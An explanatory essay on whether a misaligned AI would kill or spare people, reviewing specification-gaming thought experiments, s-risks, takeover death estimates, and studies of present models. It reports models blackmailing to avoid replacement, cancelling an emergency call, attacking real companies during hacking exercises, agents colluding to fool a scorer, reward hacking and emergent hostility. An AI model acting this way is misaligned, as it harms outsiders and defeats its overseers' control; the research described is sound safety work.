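Suppose programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Jokes don't work on everyone and soon wear off, so the AI can meet its goal better by paralysing people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers foresee this and forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keep everyone in endless bliss. Each correction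 rules out one method, and the AI then looks for the best one left.

The table applies the same reasoning to some other goals. The first two rows are Bostrom's examples, and the others are simple illustrations.

| The AI wants people to | Bodies | Minds | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Alive, with paralysed faces | Possibly unchanged | They can't undo the paralysis |
| Feel pleasure | Alive, with electrodes in the brain | Fixed in one state | They no longer want anything else |
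| Report being happy | Well enough to answer | Altered or frightened into giving the top score | They can't give a different answer |
| Approve of the AI | Possibly healthy | Rewired to approve | They can do anything except object |
| Avoid injury | Well protected | Possibly sedated | They can't travel, play sport or take risks |

In each case, the AI would also have to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. It is a separate question whether someone whose mind has been altered this much has survived.

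An AI whose goal is about people can also kill them, depending on what it measures. Suppose it wants the highest possible average happiness, and three people rate theirs at 9, 6 and 3 out of 10. The average is 6. Killing the unhappiest person raises it to 7.5, and killing the next raises it to 9. An AI that wants the highest total happiness would instead create as many people as it could, using as few resources as possible on each. One that wants the fewest injuries could reach zero by leaving no people at all. One that only wants high scores on a happiness survey could fill in the forms itself.

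Bostrom says that a superintelligence whose goal is to make people smile might know what its programmers meant, but it would still pursue that goal rather than what they meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. For example, it might find out what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same thing until they could no longer stop it.

In the discussion below *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, a commenter suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter reasons that if the AI can understand the first part, it should understand the rest. This is a good answer if developers can make an AI want what an instruction means. Danaher notes that other critics think Bostrom's examples assume that programmers write down the AI's goal.

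Developers now train AIs largely by rewarding good behaviour, so an AI that takes every word literally is less of a concern than it was in 2014. But training can still produce an AI that wants something other than what people intended. If people reward an AI for answers they like, it might learn to want people to be well, or it might learn to want their approval. Both goals would lead to the same behaviour until the AI could get approval without helping anyone. Alexander therefore prefers AIs that follow orders. If such an AI starts dissecting people, someone can tell it to stop, whereas an AI that cares only about satisfying its curiosity would have no reason to obey.

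### When almost right is worse than completely wrong

Developers who try to give an AI human values might get most of them right but make one serious mistake, which could lead to a worse future than giving it a goal unrelated to people. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

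A paperclip maximizer would kill everyone and fill space with paperclips, which can't suffer. An AI with nearly human values might fill space with living minds, and a mistake could affect all of them. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of those suffered terribly, that would be 10¹⁹ minds, over a billion times the number of people alive today.

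The mistake could be ordinary. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to create as many happy beings as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates beings with severe depression or anxiety. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might also give too much weight to a value that people once held. Some Victorians, for example, opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they considered the risk of improper dreams more important than the pain. An AI that cared only about humans could also be careless about other minds, such as conscious simulations it created for research.

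The most extreme case is an AI that does the opposite of what its developers intended. Suppose an AI is meant to maximize *V*, a perfect measure of everything people value. If an error changes *V* to −*V*, the AI will make the world as bad as it can by human standards. Tomasik calls this a toy example, and developers could guard against it with repeated checks. But small errors sometimes reverse a message. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped the hackers get in and did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have.

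Tomasik shows with a rough calculation why even a very small chance of the AI's goal being reversed could matter. Let *S* be the most suffering the future could contain, and suppose the future would contain a millionth of *S* if nobody taught the AI to care about suffering. Teaching it to minimise suffering can then prevent at most *S*/1,000,000. If the goal has a probability *p* of being reversed, the expected harm is about *p* × *S*. The expected harm would therefore exceed the benefit if *p* were above one in a million.

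An error that reverses an AI's goal is much less dangerous when the goal is to make more of something rare. If an error turned a paperclip maximizer into an AI that prevented paperclips, hardly any would be lost, because few would have existed anyway.

Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not point it towards anything worse than death. Alexander objects to Musk's truth-seeking AI that a reversed version would like boring things and sterilise Earth to make it more like the Moon. That would kill everyone, but the AI would have no reason to torture them first, so Musk's goal has a similar advantage to Yudkowsky's safeguard.

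Researchers who study suffering risks disagree about how much near misses add to the danger. Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to be close to zero if nobody tries to give AIs human values, to rise as developers partly succeed, and to fall again as they get closer to fully succeeding. But he isn't sure that near misses are worse overall than AIs without human values. An AI with roughly human values might avoid causing the worst suffering, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate minds in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. It might also build workers that could suffer, if pain were an efficient way to control them.

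Tobias Baumann has similar doubts. In the comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he writes that some AI designs might cause much more suffering than either a fully aligned or a fully misaligned AI, but that alignment work doesn't obviously make those designs more likely. He recommends research specifically on preventing the worst outcomes, alongside the usual work on giving AIs human values. DiGiovanni considers the worst suffering risks much less likely than human extinction in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*.

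### Whether a powerful AI would have any use for people

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a mature AI would have no use for human labour, which is also a reason not to expect mass exploitation. Even an AI that didn't care about people at all would be more likely to kill them than to exploit them.

The history of farming gives this some support. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, so cheaper meat grown from cells could end the practice, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves.

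But Nesov's argument applies only when people are a means to something else. If an AI's final goal is for human faces to smile, better technology can help it keep those faces alive and smiling, but can't make them unnecessary. West accepts a similar limit to his own argument. People who wanted realistic games might fill them with characters that could really suffer, and cheaper computers would let them create more.

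## What present-day models do when a task conflicts with people's interests

Nobody can yet determine an AI model's final goal by examining its internals, so researchers have to infer its motives from its behaviour. They can give a model a task that would hurt somebody if completed, change one detail of the situation at a time, and see which changes affect what the model does. Several accidents in 2026 provided similar evidence, when models harmed real outside companies during tests of their hacking skills.

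### Blackmail in an imaginary company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers had each model handle email for a fictional company and gave it a harmless goal, such as helping American industry compete. They varied whether the company's new strategy conflicted with that goal and whether the company was about to replace the model.

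The emails also revealed that the person in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In an earlier version of this scenario, quoted in Willison's blog post about the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. When the models faced both a goal conflict and replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows problems in every combination of the two conditions except the one with neither.

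Some models misbehaved when the only threat was being replaced by a new model that would pursue the same goal. An AI that cared only about the goal would have little reason to resist a successor that shared it. These models may have valued their own survival somewhat, or they may have been acting out a familiar story about machines that refuse to be switched off.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned the replacement was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services, which the company had authorized only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs, leaving the executive to die. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic attributed the harmful choices in the study to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than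 confusion. In their written reasoning, the models often acknowledged that an action was unethical before justifying it.

The scenarios were contrived. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless ways for a model to protect its goal, and put the compromising information where the model could hardly miss it. A model might reasonably have guessed that it was in a test or fiction. But Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have made it behave better, though its written remarks don't reliably show what it believed.

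Newer models do much better on these scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, reports almost no such behaviour. The model also wrote much more often than earlier models that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, some misbehaviour returned, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

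### Attacks on real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. All 15 probably belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. The model then got into one company's live database. Throughout, it generally described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

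Anthropic at first accepted that explanation but later changed its mind. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The model could read the evidence correctly, but it read it differently once it had a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

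The researchers also paused the replayed incident at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it chose its plan, it answered yes in up to 88% of cases. That figure later fell close to zero and was still there when the model published the software. When the model acknowledged a possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted that answer in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

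Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond completing the exercise, and no attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns from the same point.

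### Telling a model that its victim is real

A separate incident took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

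Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation to find out what would make the model stop. They restarted the run just before the attack and edited the summary of the model's earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

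With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the edits didn't reduce its attacks, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 in place.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. Attacks dropped sharply, though the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. It responded far more to an order than to information about a victim, which fits Opus 4.7's sensitivity to whether anyone had authorised its attack. Both results suggest that limits on the task influenced these models more than concern for the people they might harm.

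Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

Models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had only been careless, some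 of their mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

### Doubt, indifference and motivated reasoning

A simple model helps to separate the possible explanations. Let *g* be the value an AI places on finishing its task, *h* the importance it gives to harming a real person, and *p* the probability, by its own estimate, that the person is real. It attacks if

*g* > *p* × *h*

At one point in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, even an AI that considered the harm 10 times as important as the task would attack, because the expected harm would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the task. The same AI would stop if it thought the chance was above 10%.

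One of Anthropic's experiments fits this explanation. When researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original approach, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker hints had made it more likely to say that the internet might be real but had not changed what it did.

The AISI replays are harder to explain by doubt alone, because the model attacked in situations where it usually said the victim was real. Perhaps it gave the harm less weight than the task. Or it may have acted on a lower estimate of the chance that the victim was real than the one it gave when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, which they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion makes its current plan acceptable. They think the motive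 is probably a drive to complete tasks, but say this is difficult to establish.

Timing may also matter. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. AISI's edits were in a summary of past work, and a model already committed to a plan may have given them less attention than it would give a notice in its latest results.

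Motivated reasoning could prevent an AI's concern for people from protecting them. If the AI adjusts *p* until its plan looks harmless, even a large *h* will not stop it.

### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises in which an outsider was a tempting target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver an attack and the main reason it gave when it did not.

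| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
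| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate of attempted attacks alone is weak evidence of a model's motives, because the two models that never attempted one gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly gave reasons of principle, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's motives might well attempt one.

Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also unclear, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. When Anthropic replicated its incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took those actions only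 after stating that the setting was simulated.

### Attacking a company to learn about a test

The largest incident involved OpenAI's models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

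OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to solve, each by a specified method. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved that way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Much of this effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, was aimed at a check that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on.

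A passing score seems to have mattered more to these agents than doing the exercise properly, which resembles the reward-seeking AI in Cohen's thought experiment. But some agents took risks that could ruin their own run to gather information for the others, and one described such an act as altruistic. Several of the agents that took these risks already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

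The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers", the other agents. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part, although at least one refused after judging the activity malicious. An AI's willingness to make sacrifices for others is therefore not enough to protect people if the others are AIs. One OpenAI researcher said training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour, but the investigation didn't examine this.

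The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. To analyse more than a thousand very long records, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models that had taken part. They acknowledge that its analysis may have been too charitable.

### Training that produces hostile answers

In these incidents, the models harmed people and companies that happened to be useful to them, with no sign that hurting anyone was a goal in itself. Some experiments have produced models whose outputs do express such a goal, as a side effect of training on something else.

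In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about people or AI. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, and on a selected set of these it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

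The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. When the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, the model stayed well behaved. The change seems to depend on what the training implies about the character of whoever is answering. A programmer who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, while one who writes it for a class is not.

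In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that was linked to morally dubious characters in the model's training text and became stronger in the misaligned models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Because so little training could remove the hostile disposition, it doesn't look much like a fixed final goal.

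In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic found that learning to cheat during realistic training could lead a model to misbehave in unrelated ways. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. In one test after it had learned to cheat, the model tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the unrelated misbehavior, though the model still cheated.

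These results make accidental hostility more plausible, because nobody trained the models to dislike people. But the behavior of Betley's model looks more like slipping into a character than following a plan. The model gave strangers openly hostile answers and then usually answered the next question normally. An AI that really planned to kill everyone would have reason to hide its hostility.

### Whether models care about people

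Present models also show some evidence of concern for people. They can usually recognise an act as harmful, and several models in AISI's exercises held back mainly for reasons of ethics or scope. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. A different AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case.

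Recognising harm is weak evidence of caring about it, as Häggström's Go-playing AI illustrates. Mythos 5 is a milder, real example. When asked, it often judged correctly, but its judgement had little effect on what it did next. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when the question came as a private note and in 13% otherwise.

The concern may be real despite the gap, since people also act against values they sincerely hold, especially when they are absorbed in a difficult job. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, the concern might be too weak, or too rarely active, to compete with the drive to finish the task.

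### From present motives to final goals

These experiments can't measure the very slight kindness that might save people after a takeover. Suppose one model cares about a stranger a hundredth as much as about finishing its task, and another doesn't care at all. Both would attack in every replay, because each cares more about the task. But if sparing humanity took less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and the first model kept roughly the same priorities at that scale, it would let people live, while the second would kill them.

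A better test would offer a model two ways to finish its task, one harmless and the other harmful but very slightly easier. A model that cared about people even slightly would choose the harmless way, while one that didn't care at all would choose the easier one. The 22% of runs in which Mythos 5 looked for a simulated route come closest to this test, but wanting to stay within the rules would explain them just as well as wanting to avoid hurting anyone.

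Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. A model could pass a test because its goal is to help people, because its goal is to score highly, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. None of the models had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so none had to choose between keeping people alive and gaining everything it could without them.

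The incidents show that an AI can cause serious harm without hostility or a long-term plan. Mythos 5 attacked strangers for the sake of a short exercise. That counts against assuming that capable AIs will leave people alone unless they are hostile. It doesn't establish that such an AI would try to expand without limit, because a drive to finish the present task might end when the task does.

Developers will train later systems differently, and those systems may revise their own goals. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to systematically record such incidents and investigate which motives lay behind the worst ones and how training produced them.

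## How many people would die: the published estimates compared

Every published estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill is a judgement, because no takeover has happened and forecasters have no past cases to count. The estimates are useful mainly for showing what each forecaster assumes.

Some figures are conditional, meaning they describe what would happen if AIs seized power. Others are unconditional and allow for the chance that AIs never do. Someone who was sure that a takeover would kill everyone, but thought it only 10% likely, would give a conditional figure of 100% and an unconditional figure of 10%.

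### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and kill about 50% of people on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he gives most of his inputs, so readers can check the arithmetic.

His definition of extinction allows 300 years after the takeover, but he imagines most deaths happening within a few years. He counts drastic changes that people didn't agree to as death. He also counts uploading someone against their will as death, unless they would accept it on reflection.

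He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else pays them to. He thinks such a motive would fail to protect people about 20% of the time, for instance because the AIs were impatient or competing with one another. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

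0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He therefore lowers the failure rate to 15%, and the result rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that expansion kills a large share of people. He trims this to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. Everyone dies in 15% of cases, and some people survive in the other 10%.

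The other two causes add less to the chance of extinction. Greenblatt estimates a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want to kill or alter people. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he estimates a 5% chance that the takeover itself will, with an average of 25% of people killed in the takeover.

He doesn't show exactly how he combines these figures. If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes extinction from all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78%. That makes extinction about 22% likely, close to his rounded figure of 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is

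0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

Greenblatt's average combines a one-in-four chance that everyone dies with many milder outcomes, including takeovers that kill almost nobody, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity will die.

### Which assumption matters most

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%, and his estimates imply the same chance that AIs have no motive to spare people. The table is based on the assumptions that these two possibilities are the same and that the causes of death are independent. It shows the effect of changing one of his inputs at a time.

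| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 22% | 50% |
| No AI wants to kill or alter people | 19% | 47% |
| The takeover itself is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| 50% chance of a motive to spare people | 54% | 71% |
| 15% chance of such a motive | 86% | 91% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether AIs have a motive to spare people. One reader of the notes agrees with the basic reasoning but puts the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. If only that estimate is changed, Greenblatt's method gives a very high chance of extinction.

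Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful. In the discussion below the Redwood Research notes, he puts the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at about 35%. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs care about trading with agents they can't communicate with and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these chances were independent, at least one motive would exist in 84% of cases (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), almost the same as his original 85%. But Greenblatt accepts that they are correlated, because if kindness is rare, the AIs and their possible trading partners probably both lack it.

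He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that 25% replaces his earlier 15% for expansion, the arithmetic above gives a 32% chance of extinction from all causes.

The average death toll also depends heavily on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt expects fewer deaths partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Several readers objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreign customers to trade with, while an AI might need neither. He replied that rulers funded by mineral wealth also need few citizens, and that an AI could gain power gradually without provoking people by killing them. Another reader suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war, since the war would hurt people more than machines.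 Greenblatt thought even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

### Other estimates of deaths after a takeover

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He was arguing against people who put the chance at 99%, but he also thought Soares's post failed to explain why it wasn't 1%. Elsewhere in 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, which again implies about a 50% chance of mass death if AIs take over. He warned that these guesses were very imprecise and changed from day to day.

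Another participant in the same discussion first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. The participant later lowered the 50% to about 20%.

John Clark Levin, who thinks a hostile AI would probably either lose early or kill everyone, disagrees with Greenblatt and expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. His unconditional forecast has three parts:

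- a 29% chance that everyone dies, or that only a tiny fraction live on in zoo-like conditions
- an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die
- a 63% chance that less than 1% die

Levin doesn't explain how he gets from these figures to 89%. The numbers work if takeovers make up exactly the 29% and the 8%, and the takeovers in the 8% kill half of humanity on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.89

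This reading assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points instead represented nearly bloodless takeovers, the average death toll after a takeover would fall to 0.33 / 0.47, or 70%. Levin's figure therefore depends on nearly bloodless takeovers being very unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. Greenblatt's method would give a similar estimate, about a 99% chance of extinction, if the chance that AIs had a motive to spare people were only 1%.

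Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares wrote in 2023 that he would not count people as having survived if the AI replaced them with an optimised imitation of humanity. He could see no plausible future after such a takeover without something he would call death. But Greenblatt also counts drastic, unwanted changes as death, so definitions can't explain most of the gap between 25% and near-certainty. He says counting every upload without informed consent as death would make little difference to his numbers.

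| Forecaster | What the figure measures | Estimate if AIs take over |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance that everyone dies | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | About 50% |
| Christiano | Chance that billions die | About 50% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | About 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Chance that everyone dies | Near-certainty |

### From conditional to unconditional risk

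The unconditional risk from takeover is the conditional figure multiplied by the chance of a takeover. With Christiano's 22% chance of takeover, Greenblatt's original estimates would imply a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover and an average death toll of 11%. Christiano gave a further 9% chance that most people would die without a takeover, such as in a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI.

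Lists of famous people's "p(doom)", or probability of doom, often mix these quantities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more than 95% for Yudkowsky, 46% for Christiano and less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. Christiano's 46% was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%.

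*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly gives Ord's one-in-six estimate as a probability of extinction, although Ord also counts outcomes that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential. It also reports a forecast from the forecasting platform Metaculus that is more directly about deaths. In March 2026, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

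### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

The most widely quoted survey question combines extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

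Nobody can tell from these answers how many deaths the researchers expected. Someone who answered 5% might see a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of survival under AI rule, or a 4.9% chance of permanent but comfortable disempowerment and a 0.1% chance of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a mean of 14.4% from the same survey, for the next 100 years, simply "extinction risk".

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Others have since asked different groups similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event before it began. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the question's wording slightly, so their answers don't show that expert opinion had moved that far.

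In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI researchers' question. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published expert polls.

### Surveys that separate them

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll from December 2025, shows how much p(doom) depends on the definition of doom. Respondents gave separate probabilities for mass death and for disempowerment without mass death, assuming that developers build AI with general human-level abilities. The median was 15% for each. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and even fewer answered some of the others, so the medians mean little. But one respondent gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it. That person's p(doom) would be 15% if doom means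 only mass death and 75% if it also includes disempowerment. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a question on definitions did not count disempowerment as doom.

Forecasters in larger projects usually make predictions about deaths. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants gave separate forecasts for AI catastrophes and for extinction caused by AI.

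| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide, but both groups seem to have expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. That fits poorly with Levin's view that partial extermination is unlikely, though the catastrophes the groups considered didn't have to involve a takeover.

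The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. The median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow.

This definition excludes a takeover that kills no one, even if it is permanent, and could exclude gradual starvation over several decades. It includes disasters in which people used AI to kill others and no AI took power. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a takeover or of extinction.

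Estimates can change greatly with the period and the range of outcomes they cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12%. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years.

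## Extinction compared with survival without power

A takeover that killed 99% of people would cause almost as many deaths as one that killed everyone, but many philosophers think the greatest loss in extinction is everything that survivors and their descendants could have gone on to do. After a takeover, though, survivors might not be free to do much of it.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that peace and the first war differ more than the two wars do. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

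Parfit argued that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were one day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. If 1% of people survived a war, they could resume this history, but it would end if nobody survived.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimates how many future lives would be lost to extinction. If Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on it, over a million times as many as are alive today.

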